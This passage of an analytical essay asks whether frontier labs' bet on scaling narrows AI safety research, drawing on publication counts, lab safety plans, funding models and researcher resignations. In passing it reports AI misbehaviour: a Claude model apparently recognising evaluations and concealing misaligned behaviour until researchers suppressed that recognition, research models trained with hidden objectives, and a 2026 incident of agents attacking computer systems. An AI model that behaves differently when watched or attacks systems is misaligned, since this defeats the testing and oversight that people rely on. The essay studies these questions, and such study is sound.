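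Experiments outside the labs support the first half of this worry. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories. Readers rated the stories more highly when the writers could get ideas from a language model, but those stories also resembled one another more. March's simulation showed a similar trade-off between individual and collective benefit.

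Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto found in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) that expert reviewers judged a model's research ideas to be more novel than those of human researchers. But when the team had the model generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. If each researcher in a lab asked the model for one idea, none of them would notice the repetition, but the lab might notice after a year that they had all been working on variations of the same few projects.

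The pattern also appears at a much larger scale. A 2026 study in *Nature* by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, covering about 41 million scientific papers, found that scientists who use AI publish more and are cited more, but that AI-assisted research covers a range of topics about 5 percent narrower. Much of the AI in that study was older data-analysis software, which draws people toward questions with plenty of data. This mechanism differs from a shared source of ideas, but it would push safety research toward whatever is easy to measure on existing language models.

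None of these studies looked at a frontier lab, and the language models in the two experiments are far weaker than those of late 2026. Newer models might offer more variety, especially if asked to. AI assistance could also help dissenters. In 2023 a researcher with an unpopular idea needed spare time to test it, and an AI agent can now do much of that work if the lab allows the computation. Whether AI narrows a lab's research may therefore depend on whether people use it mainly to choose questions or to pursue questions they already had.

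### Growth, and argument about means

The best evidence against this account is that Anthropic is no longer a small group of like-minded people. It has grown from about forty employees in Vendrov's first weeks to more than 5,000, so those early colleagues could make up at most about 1 percent of the staff. Three former employees and two others familiar with the company told Nolan that it had struggled at times to hold on to its safety-conscious culture. A source told Axios that Amodei himself has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, a worry he would not have if the company filtered perfectly for people who share its mission.

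Growth probably diversifies a lab's research less than it diversifies its employees' motives. A recruit who joined for the stock has no rival theory of how AI might go wrong, and is unlikely to use their influence to promote one. Many new employees presumably also work in jobs, such as sales, where they have no say over the safety program. The people who choose the program's projects could remain a small, fairly uniform group even when the company as a whole is large and varied.

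People who agree about a lab's purpose can still disagree about how to achieve it. *Culture Clash* even suggests how a shared purpose could encourage such disagreement. Managers who trust their staff's aims delegate more, and staff with that freedom may try methods the managers would not have picked. This would work only if the shared beliefs don't extend beyond the purpose. None of the three beliefs that the Post lists at Anthropic concerns which safety technique will succeed. But the belief that superhuman AI is inevitable does affect research, because someone who accepts it has little reason to study how the world might avoid building it.

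In the wider safety community, people with the same friends and funders have reached opposite conclusions. Nolan reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This is clearly not groupthink, since the two sides disagree about whether a company should be allowed to keep developing AI. But both appear to expect current methods to produce extremely powerful AI.

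## Whether the scaling bet narrows safety research

The beliefs that a lab's staff share can harm safety research only by changing what people study. The argument that they do so has four steps:

1. A lab expects advanced AI to be a scaled-up version of today's models.
2. That forecast decides which dangers its researchers think are real.
3. Staff, computation and permission to publish go to work on those dangers.
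4. Problems outside the forecast therefore go unstudied.

The argument that a bet on scaling narrows safety research has several steps, and any of them can fail. Researchers who share a forecast can still disagree about the dangers, and a lab that worries about a danger may fund other work because its customers want it. Research plans show what labs expect and fear, and counts of published papers give a rough picture of what they study. There is the least evidence, for or against, on how managers allocate computing power and permission to publish, because they mostly make those decisions in private.

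### What Google DeepMind assumes

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's forecast in unusual detail, listing five assumptions behind the company's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. They expect the current way of building AI to continue, and they see no reason for AI's abilities to stop at human level. They are unsure when powerful systems will arrive but find 2030 plausible. They think AI may speed up its own development. They expect no sudden jump in ability unless inputs such as computation jump too.

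Their "current paradigm" covers any approach that applies large amounts of computation and data through learning and search, and improves the algorithms along the way. This includes agents that use software tools as well as larger language models. It would probably also include a new kind of neural network, so the assumption rules out less than it first seems to.

Shah and colleagues also consider what would happen if they were wrong. If progress within the current paradigm stalled, much of their research would lose its relevance, but AI would also stop short of the abilities they fear. It would be much worse if a new paradigm replaced the current one, because AI would keep getting more powerful while many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate". The hypothetical Lab A, whose five programs all fail together, has the same problem, though in this case the lab itself has described it.

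Their case for the forecast rests partly on what the labs do. They argue that companies have put so much money and training into the current paradigm that any rival starts far behind, and that there is less reason to invest in alternatives as long as progress continues. They concede that the rising cost of scaling makes a cheaper method more attractive. The argument is reasonable as a prediction about which AI will arrive first, but it has no bearing on whether an alternative would be safer. It is also partly circular, because the labs' reluctance to develop alternatives becomes evidence that none will appear, and so a reason not to prepare for one.

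At least one large lab openly makes the forecast and gives reasons for it. The forecast decides whether some dangers look real, but not all. It clearly did so for *goal drift*, where a model learns so much while running that its concepts change and its goals change with them. Shah and colleagues set this problem aside because the models of early 2025 seemed to learn too weakly while running, and because they doubted this would change without a new architecture. They recommended watching for signs that the danger was becoming more plausible. They also deferred the risks of superintelligence and of systems that edit their own weights.

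Shah and colleagues leave out what they call structural risks, which include harm from many interacting AI systems where no single one is at fault. They accept that these risks are real and call them "a much bigger category" than accidents. But each one seems to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that a developer can't create alone. Their decision depends on whose job they think the problem is, not on their forecast about scaling, so a lab with no view about scaling could make the same decision.

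Even so, the choice leaves a gap in the defenses they do plan. In planning against misuse, they assume that dangerous abilities will appear in a large model that one company controls and can lock down. But they also point out that a dangerous ability could emerge from several easily copied components working together. Locking down one component would then achieve little, because an attacker could rebuild it without the safeguards.

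Time pressure explains much of the narrowing that the four-step argument attributes to the forecast. Because powerful AI might come soon, Shah and colleagues want defenses that a company could add to its existing process at short notice. They say that some other approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. They think longer-term research, such as the theory of agents and formal mathematical methods, is also worth funding, but they don't base their main defenses on it.

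Time pressure has also narrowed research at an organization with no products and no scaling bet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that was long one of the main advocates of the theory of agents, moved away from that work because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in the time available. People who expect AGI soon may drop slow research wherever they work, and an outside observer could easily mistake this for the labs' influence.

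### A plan for easy, hard and impossible safety

Anthropic's 2023 plan is good evidence that a capability forecast doesn't settle which dangers look real. The company accepted the scaling forecast but planned different work for easy, hard and unsolvable versions of the safety problem. If safety were moderately easy, Anthropic expected to make progress by improving techniques such as Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. If it were harder, interpretability looked most promising. If it were close to impossible, the company might try to halt AI progress while safety research caught up.

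Anthropic also separated research that makes models better behaved from research that tries to show where those methods fail, and compared the two to the blue and red teams in a military exercise. A lab that worried only about the dangers its scaling forecast suggested would have little use for a red team. The objection therefore refutes the strong claim that everyone who accepts the scaling forecast will end up fearing the same things.

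A weaker version of the claim that the scaling bet narrows safety research still holds, because the portfolio mostly concerned large models like today's. The plan treats problems that come from institutions, competition or many interacting systems differently. Anthropic wrote that it might shift toward helping policymakers with structural risks if safety turned out to be easy. But many interacting agents could also cause trouble if making a single model safe is hard, and then nobody would have time to spare for that problem.

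Shah and colleagues describe their safety plan as most similar to Anthropic's, but with much more weight on security, monitoring and training for unusual situations. They contrast it with OpenAI's 2022 plan, which aimed above all to automate safety research. All three labs expected scaling to continue, yet they chose different priorities. This shared forecast seems to have determined what kind of system they study, but left them considerable freedom in how to study it.

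### Competing for one pool of chips

Safety researchers at a lab compete with everyone else there for computation. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computation as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. Demand has historically exceeded supply. Gan, an economist, models a lab that gives 50 percent of its computation to making models more capable, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. The 5 percent is an assumption, and even an accurate figure for safety as a whole wouldn't show how a lab divides that share among research agendas.

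Safety research could narrow without anyone rejecting an idea, because it draws on a shared pool of computation. Any extra computation for safety must come from customers or from the effort to build stronger models. A safety project that also improves the product gives the lab something in return for the computation, while the backers of a project on a kind of AI the lab doesn't sell must argue for it on safety grounds alone. Even a manager who was completely undecided about the future of AI would have the same reason to favor the first project, so a skewed budget is not by itself evidence of a skewed forecast.

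### Eighty papers from three labs

The best count of what labs published is now out of date. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on building AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, and assigned each paper to the single best-fitting category. They then used the companies' incentives to predict which categories would grow.

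| Category | Papers | What they expected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | Stays well studied |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Stays well studied |
| Robustness | 10 | Stays well studied |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Stays well studied |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | Grows somewhat |
| Honest AI | 3 | Grows somewhat |
| Safety by design | 2 | Stays slow |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Grows somewhat |
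| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Stays slow |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Stays slow |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Grows somewhat |

Human feedback took 39 percent of the papers and interpretability 24 percent. The effective number of approaches is

N = 80² / (31² + 19² + 10² + 9² + 3² + 3² + 2² + 2² + 1²) = 6,400 / 1,530 ≈ 4.2

out of eleven categories. It is hard to say whether 4.2 is low. Research in any field clusters around a few topics, and Delaney and colleagues did not count papers from universities or non-profits for comparison.

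The papers look even less varied when grouped by assumption. Delaney and colleagues define safety by design as the search for alternatives to *deep learning*, the training of many-layered neural networks on which all current frontier models depend. If the other 78 papers all took deep learning for granted, grouping by that assumption gives an effective number of about 1.05. This slightly exaggerates the lack of variety, since some work on power-seeking or honesty might apply to other kinds of AI, but it supports the weaker claim that the labs studied many problems in one kind of system.

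The three categories that Delaney and colleagues expected to stay slow fit the four-step argument badly, because only safety by design lies outside the scaling forecast. A lab that believed only in scaling still had good reason to study the other two, model organisms and groups of interacting agents. Anyone who expects scaled-up models to become deceptive has an obvious reason to build model organisms, and the labs were already developing the agents that would interact.

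Delaney and colleagues attributed these two gaps to incentives. Publicity about a deliberately deceptive model could alarm customers and invite regulation, and a company that has demonstrated a fault in its own technology may find it harder to plead ignorance in court. When several companies' agents cause an accident together, it may be unclear whom to blame, which weakens each company's reason to prevent it. For these two topics, such commercial incentives explain the 2024 numbers better than the scaling bet does.

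### Publication review and unpublished work

A count of a lab's papers includes only the research it chose to release. Delaney and colleagues note that labs may hold back safety research because it could help competitors or foreign governments, or teach attackers how to get around a defense. Sometimes researchers don't want to spend weeks writing a paper. Interpretability research is less risky to publish than work on resisting attacks, so the published record probably overstates how much interpretability work labs do and understates their work on resisting attacks.

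Company policy can quickly change how much research a lab publishes. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found signs that published AI research fell generally between 2023 and 2024, and particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. The paper cites journalists' reports that the company may be withholding work for competitive reasons, and also notes its move from pure research toward building its Gemini models. A lab's mission can also lead it to withhold research. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

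Missing papers could change the effective number, though perhaps only modestly. If the labs had withheld as many papers on robustness and evaluations as they published, the figure would rise from 4.2 to about 4.7. The search also missed some DeepMind work on cooperation among agents, because the titles lacked the right keywords or the first author worked elsewhere. Ten such papers would raise the figure to about 5.0. Human feedback would stay well ahead after either correction, though the first would put robustness and evaluations about level with interpretability. Neither would change the count by assumption much, unless the labs had unpublished work on alternatives to deep learning.

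Publication review could also narrow research directly, if staff avoid subjects they expect the company to suppress. Researchers who want a public reputation have good reason to choose topics that will pass review. The available counts can't detect this, because a project nobody started looks the same in them as one the company blocked from publication.

### How the 2024 forecast fared

Delaney and colleagues were wrong about model organisms. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. OpenAI researchers published work the same year on models that became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice in a narrow area. In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues propose stress tests in which a separate team tries to disprove an assumption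 of a safety plan, and note that such tests can produce model organisms for further study.

This counts against the simple view that a lab gradually loses interest in everything else once it has made its bet. It also counts against a purely commercial explanation, since the companies took up research that Delaney and colleagues thought could embarrass the companies. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for one exception, writing that Anthropic's researchers had pioneered the method and might continue with it whatever the incentives. In this case, the lab's mission seems to have widened the research.

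"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" found no lab papers on AI control up to July 2024, but predicted that labs would become interested if outsiders showed it was promising. That prediction was right. By April 2025, control was the second of Google DeepMind's two lines of defense against misaligned AI, with monitoring and restricted access meant to limit the damage if training fails. Work on control began mostly outside the labs, so they can evidently adopt other people's ideas, at least when those ideas work on the models they already have.

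The result for multi-agent safety is mixed. Google DeepMind researchers argued in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general intelligence might first appear as a network of less capable agents, and they proposed controlled markets where these agents could interact. This is a serious proposal from inside a lab, but it took much less computation than a program of experiments would. Delaney and colleagues had expected multi-agent safety to become more relevant as companies deployed more agents. The 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems has presumably made the topic hard to ignore.

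The forecast for safety by design still looks sound. Its most ambitious version aims for mathematical proof that a system's risk stays below a set limit, and the £59 million commitment that Delaney and colleagues mention came from the British government. No later count uses the same eleven categories, so these judgments rest on examples, and a few prominent papers can make an agenda look healthier than it is. The pattern is still suggestive, because the agendas that grew, model organisms and control, both apply to scaled-up language models, while safety by design, which would replace such models, has stayed mostly outside the labs.

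### Google DeepMind's retreat from reverse-engineering

Evidence can also lead a lab to change its agenda without changing its forecast. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in a post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would now use whatever methods make progress on practical safety problems.

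The team had spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*, tools that try to break a network's internal activity down into separate, understandable concepts. The team measured success by how accurately a tool could reconstruct the activity from a small number of concepts. Better scores were hard to interpret because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a given error meant for safety.

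Practical tests were more informative, and the results were disappointing. The team had predicted that a detector built from these concepts would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it mostly did not. The tools also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They were still useful for finding things researchers had not thought to look for.

A case at Anthropic illustrates what the team wants instead. When the company tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to zero, apparently because the model had become good at recognizing tests. Researchers found an internal pattern associated with that recognition and subtracted it, and misaligned behavior returned at a rate of about 8 percent. They did this without fully understanding how the network works.

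The retreat is evidence against the view that a shared outlook makes a lab unable to change course. The team dropped a favored program after some of its predictions failed, while keeping the same employer and the same kind of model. Interpretability was already the second-largest category in 2024, so the team may even add to the variety of the industry's research if it now works on less crowded problems.

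A commenter on the post objected that asking researchers to show in advance how their work will make AI safe, and preferring work that will be useful within ten years, could steer them away from the curiosity that produces deep discoveries. Newton, the commenter argued, could not have explained the uses of mechanics before inventing it. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. They disagree about whether AI safety needs a scientific breakthrough or many small improvements, and the team's failed experiments with one tool don't settle that question.

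The new approach also depends more on today's models than the old one did. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) presents it as a move to work that researchers can test on current systems. Such testing is a good way for researchers to avoid fooling themselves, and the sparse autoencoder episode shows why it was attractive. But a project about some other kind of AI cannot pass a test that requires a current model, however careful the work is. Good experimental standards could therefore narrow a lab's assumptions while improving its results.

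### Harms from products already in use

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. Corporate safety work increasingly focused on training and testing models before release, and research on ethics and bias had become largely a university subject.

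They then searched titles and abstracts for words about high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Crediting each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, they found 67 such papers from companies (4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers) and 217 from universities (6 percent of the universities'). Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, meaning a preoccupation with AI as a threat to human existence.

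The comparison with universities makes both explanations harder to accept in full. Universities don't sell chatbots, and most of their researchers have made no scaling bet, yet they rarely studied these subjects either. The gap between 4 and 6 percent also hides large differences between topics:

| Topic | Share of corporate papers | Share of academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.6% | 1.5% |
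| Misinformation | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Factual and coding errors | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Relative to their total output, companies studied errors about twice as often as universities did, but studied medicine and misinformation less often. We would expect both results if companies chose topics for their business value, because customers will stop paying for a product that makes things up, while much of the harm in medicine and misinformation falls on other people. Belief in scaling doesn't obviously predict either result.

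The numbers are small, and the keyword search was crude. It identified medical papers by words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have missed a paper about patients that used none of them. Companies may also study live products without publishing the results, because the same records that reveal a harm could help someone sue them. Universities are an imperfect control group. Strauss and colleagues argue that concern about existential risk has spread to academia too, and outside researchers have little access to the data needed to study products in use.

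### How funding can tilt a field honestly

A field can become lopsided even if no funder gives an order and no researcher changes their mind. The philosophers Holman and Bruner illustrate this with a medical disaster in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). In the 1970s and 1980s, many doctors believed that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks, but researchers disagreed about how to test the drugs. A cautious group around Harvard wanted to test whether patients lived longer, which took years and was expensive. Others measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

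Drug companies funded researchers who preferred the quick measure. Those researchers published more, organized conferences, wrote textbooks and sat on government panels, and their measure became the standard one. A researcher who had begun to find deadly side effects lost his industry contracts. A large trial that finally counted deaths showed that the drugs killed patients. The estimated death toll is in the tens of thousands or more. The leading industry-funded researchers had held the same views before they took the money, so nobody had needed to corrupt them.

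Holman and Bruner tested the idea in a simulation. Twenty researchers choose between two treatments, one that works 50 percent of the time and one that works 45 percent of the time. Each researcher has a method that makes the treatments look a little better or worse than they are. Industry gives extra resources to anyone whose method makes the worse treatment look better than it is. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement learns the method of an existing researcher, who is more likely to be a productive one.

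Suppose 20 researchers each run 75 trials in a round, so each has a 5 percent chance of training the next newcomer. If industry pays for one of them to run another 100 trials, that researcher's chance rises to 175 out of 1,600, or about 11 percent. The advantage builds up over many rounds, and even modest funding made the group noticeably less likely to settle on the better treatment. Neutral funding from a public agency can make this worse if it rewards productivity, because industry funding has already made its recipients more productive.

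Something similar can happen in AI labs. Some safety researchers work on human feedback, which also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, and others work on the theory of agents, which does not. A lab hires more of the first group and gives them more computation, so they publish more and train more of the next generation. After ten years the field regards human feedback as the center of the subject, and everyone in it sincerely believes in their own work.

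The parallel with the medical case is imperfect, because funders there favored a method that gave the wrong answer, while a lab that funds human feedback may only be choosing a useful topic over a less useful one, which is not an error. Safety evaluations are a closer match, since the company that builds a model can also choose the test. Delaney and colleagues warn that labs have an incentive to prefer tests that are easy to pass. The practical tests that Google DeepMind's interpretability team now favors need watching for a related reason. They are quick substitutes for the larger goal, as a regular heartbeat was for the outcome that mattered in the medical case. The team's rule is that success on a test should change one's mind about progress toward that goal. This is the right rule, but it is hard to apply to systems that don't yet exist.

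Holman and Bruner's mechanism also requires some initial variety, because funders can only select among methods that already exist. If a lab recruits only people who agree from the start, its hiring has already narrowed the research, and funders have no variety left to select from.

### A comparison that could separate the causes

Belief in scaling, commercial usefulness, ease of experiment and secrecy all predict plenty of papers on language models and few on alternatives. Counting more lab papers will not tell them apart. The comparison has to include organizations that have some of these features and lack others:

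| | Sells AI models | Does not sell AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Expects scaling to produce AGI | Frontier labs | Safety non-profits that share the forecast |
| Doubts or ignores that forecast | Companies selling other kinds of AI | Many university groups |

Suppose that the share of safety work on something other than scaled-up models is 12 percent in university groups that doubt the forecast, 5 percent at non-profits that share it, and 3 percent at frontier labs. Belief in the forecast would then account for up to seven points of the difference, and selling models for about two. These numbers are invented, but researchers could collect real ones. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines the topics and methods of safety research in a collection of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and someone could add each author's employer to a similar collection.

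People choose employers partly for shared beliefs, so this comparison would still confuse a lab's effect on its researchers with its hiring. Tracking researchers who move would help separate the two. If researchers who studied groups of agents at a university drop the subject within two years of joining a lab, while similar colleagues who stayed carry on, the lab is probably responsible. If they had already dropped it before moving, hiring is the better explanation.

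Safety researchers may choose their projects because large language models are easy to experiment on, and that explanation needs a different test. A funder could give university groups as much computing power as a lab's safety team has, with no conditions on the topic. If those groups chose much the same projects as the lab, the convenience of the models would explain the lab's choices better than its staff's beliefs do.

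The most direct evidence is in the labs' own records of safety projects that staff proposed and managers turned down. An outside reviewer could rate each proposal on its cost, its usefulness to the product and whether it assumes that scaling will continue. If managers turned down proposals that rejected this assumption more often than equally cheap and useful ones that accepted it, the scaling bet would be narrowing the research. The records would also cover unpublished work, but not ideas that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal. To learn about those, the reviewer would have to ask current and former staff.

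## What researchers' departures show

Researchers who quit a lab and explain why can describe things that a count of papers leaves out, such as projects their managers refused or gave too little computing power. Since 2024, many people have left OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft and given their reasons in public. Most of these resignations are not evidence of monoculture. For example, someone who leaves because a company is moving too fast may agree with its leaders about everything else.

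### Exit, voice and loyalty

People who dislike what an organization is doing can leave it or argue inside it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses *exit* and *voice* in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though trucks competed with it for long-distance freight. Hirschman argued that the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, were the first to switch to trucks. Because the railway could rely on public money, losing their business didn't force it to improve.

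A lab can lose its critics in the same way. The researchers most bothered by a neglected danger are the most likely to resign over it, which makes the remaining staff more alike (the attrition in Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition cycle). *Loyalty*, Hirschman's third term, is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment. It gives them time to persuade managers, but managers have little reason to listen to someone who will obviously never quit.

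Hirschman also considered organizations whose output affects even the people who leave. Unlike a shopper who changes brands, a researcher who quits an AI lab still has to live in a world with its models. Researchers may therefore feel a stronger duty to stay as the danger grows, to prevent the worst. This makes staying hard to interpret, because a lab's most worried employees may be the ones who feel least able to leave.

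An organization can tolerate dissent and still ignore it. Hirschman drew on an account of how American officials gave colleagues who doubted the Vietnam War a recognized role as the house skeptic, then discounted whatever they said. Daniel Kokotajlo, who did governance research at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, described something similar when New York Magazine interviewed eight former lab employees in October 2026. According to a summary on the Chinese site Huxiu, he said that OpenAI's leaders were very good at hearing everyone out, but that they would say they agreed and then do nothing.

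When dissenters leave a lab, it always becomes more uniform. The effect on the industry depends on what they do next. If 80 of a lab's 100 researchers favor approach A and 20 favor approach B, but managers let only 5 of the 20 work on B, so 95 work on A, the effective number of approaches is 1 / (0.95² + 0.05²), or about 1.10.

| What the 20 do | Effective number, old lab | Effective number, industry |
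|---|---|---|
| Stay, with 5 working on B | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Leave and found a lab that works on B | 1 | 1.47 |
| Leave and found a lab that works on A | 1 | 1 |
| Leave the industry | 1 | 1 |

The industry gains in only one of the three cases where the 20 researchers leave, and it gains because 15 people can then work on what they believe in. If the old lab had let all 20 work on B, the industry's figure would have stayed at 1.47 when they left. The headcount also omits the criticism that the 20 gave their colleagues working on A, which stops when they leave.

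### Leaving over research direction

The most direct complaint about a scaling bet comes from John Langford, a machine-learning researcher who helped set up a group of about 50 people called AI Frontiers inside Microsoft Research in 2023. Much of the group's work was on AI agents, but Langford and others in New York wanted to develop new basic capabilities, including by changing the standard network design to let a model reuse its own internal results. In September 2026 Microsoft moved the group into Microsoft AI, a much larger division whose leaders had come from the start-up Inflection. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) wrote that "the core philosophy there is scaling, and aggressively not research."

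He acknowledged that bigger models predict better and that the returns to scaling are far more predictable than the returns to research, which matters to a business. But he argued that the returns to research are also large, and pointed to experiments at ByteDance suggesting that a variant of his group's design might match an ordinary model twice its size. He left Microsoft AI because he could not get such ideas seriously considered there, and he did not go back to Microsoft Research because he expected that his work there would have no path to being used either.

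Microsoft describes the move differently. Its page for AI Frontiers says the lab joined Microsoft AI and would continue its agent and model research there, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the agent work survived and the more basic work did not. Langford said every other founding member of the group's leadership seemed to have reached the same conclusion, which makes it less likely that this was a personal dispute between him and a new boss.

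Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research lab in 2013, had argued for years that language models, however large, will never reach human-level intelligence, because they learn from text rather than from how the physical world behaves. In 2025 Meta built a new superintelligence division around large language models and put LeCun under its much younger head. He announced in November that he was leaving to start a company, though he said Meta would be a partner. He later told the Financial Times that the people Meta had hired for the new division were "completely LLM-pilled".

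Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 after almost seven years. He had led work on its reasoning models, which made the company a great deal of money, and he said he wanted to explore kinds of research that were hard to do there. In February, the Financial Times reported that he had asked for more staff and computation to study *continual learning*, in which a model keeps learning after release. According to the newspaper's sources, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought OpenAI's existing approach was more promising. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected the wider claim that OpenAI was neglecting long-term work. He said foundational research still used most of the company's computation and included hundreds of projects researchers had started themselves.

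These three cases are good evidence that a company's bet on scaling can push out research on alternatives. They are weaker evidence about mission-driven labs, because neither Microsoft nor Meta is one. Commercial caution and a few confident leaders seem to have been enough to push the research out. The cases are weaker still as evidence about safety, since none of the three men worked mainly on it, but they are indirectly relevant. Google DeepMind set goal drift aside partly because its researchers doubted that models would learn much while running unless they had a new architecture. A lab that turns down work on continual learning gives its safety team less reason to prepare for it, and less to experiment on if a rival develops it first.

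These researchers also differ in how far they departed from the consensus. Langford's improved network is still a large neural network trained on a lot of text, so most existing safety methods would probably apply to it. LeCun's proposal would change much more.

### Freedom to publish

Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and later advised it on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. When he resigned in October 2024, he gave several reasons, including a wish to be more independent. A prominent one was that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he thought important, because so many people at OpenAI now reviewed its research. He accepted that some limits were reasonable for a company and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but the constraints had become too much for him. OpenAI said that it fully supported his decision and that independent work could give him a wider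 impact. It also broke up his team, AGI Readiness, and moved its members to other groups.

Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025. Wired reported that December that he had told colleagues in a parting message that the economic research team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Other sources told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings that AI could hurt the economy. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in a memo to staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but, as the company putting AI into the world, also had to build solutions. A spokesperson said OpenAI had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of the team's work.

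These departures are better evidence that a lab's published work understates certain harms than that the lab is an intellectual monoculture. Neither man left over OpenAI's choice of theory of AI, and a company could suppress or publish awkward findings about jobs whether it had one research program or many. The possibility that published work understates these harms affects how we read any count of papers.

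New York Magazine also interviewed Pamela Mishkin, who ran economic research at OpenAI before she left. According to Huxiu, she said that safety debates had long been split between present problems such as bias and the distant possibility of extinction, so the economic shocks in between were easy to overlook. If the people who study those shocks also have trouble publishing, the labs will soon have fewer of them.

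### Superalignment and the missing computation

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team was to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, check that it was trustworthy, and use large amounts of computation to run many copies of it on the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computation it had secured by then.

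The promise was smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and excluded anything the company bought later. Suppose OpenAI used all the compute it had secured by then, an amount C, in the first year, and its use tripled each year after that. It would use C + 3C + 9C + 27C = 40C over the four years, and the promised 0.2C would be 0.5 percent of the total. These growth figures are invented, but the promised share would have shrunk quickly at any realistic growth rate.

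Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computation and that it never came close to getting the 20 percent. Some of these people said OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the figure. The team still produced useful work. In December 2023 it published a study of *weak-to-strong generalization*, which used a small model to supervise a larger one as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. The larger model often did better than its supervisor, though not as well as it could have with correct labels.

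Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. He resigned on May 14, 2024, saying he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike, who left the same week, wrote instead that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes his line that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The company dissolved the team and said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research.

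Superalignment accepted the scaling forecast completely and even planned to solve the problem with scaled-up models, so it was not a dissenting agenda. OpenAI's leaders had endorsed its premise in public and put a co-founder in charge. The team lost out because it competed for chips with products that brought in money, so hiring people with unusual ideas about AI would not have helped it.

John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment research after Leike and left for Anthropic that August. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, but stressed that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in the field. A departing founder has reasons to be polite, and Schulman may also have been describing the company just after it had received a lot of bad publicity on this subject. Still, his statement deserves some weight, and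 it suggests that conditions differed between teams or improved after May.

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. It was separate from the similarly named Superalignment team, and had six or seven people. OpenAI had set it up in September 2024 to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. The team's head, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist, and the others moved to different teams. OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganization at a fast-moving company. That seems fair as far as research goes, because the team had no safety agenda of its own. The closure may have mattered more for employees' ability to speak up, if they had used the team to raise doubts about whether OpenAI was keeping to its mission.

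### Too fast: Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

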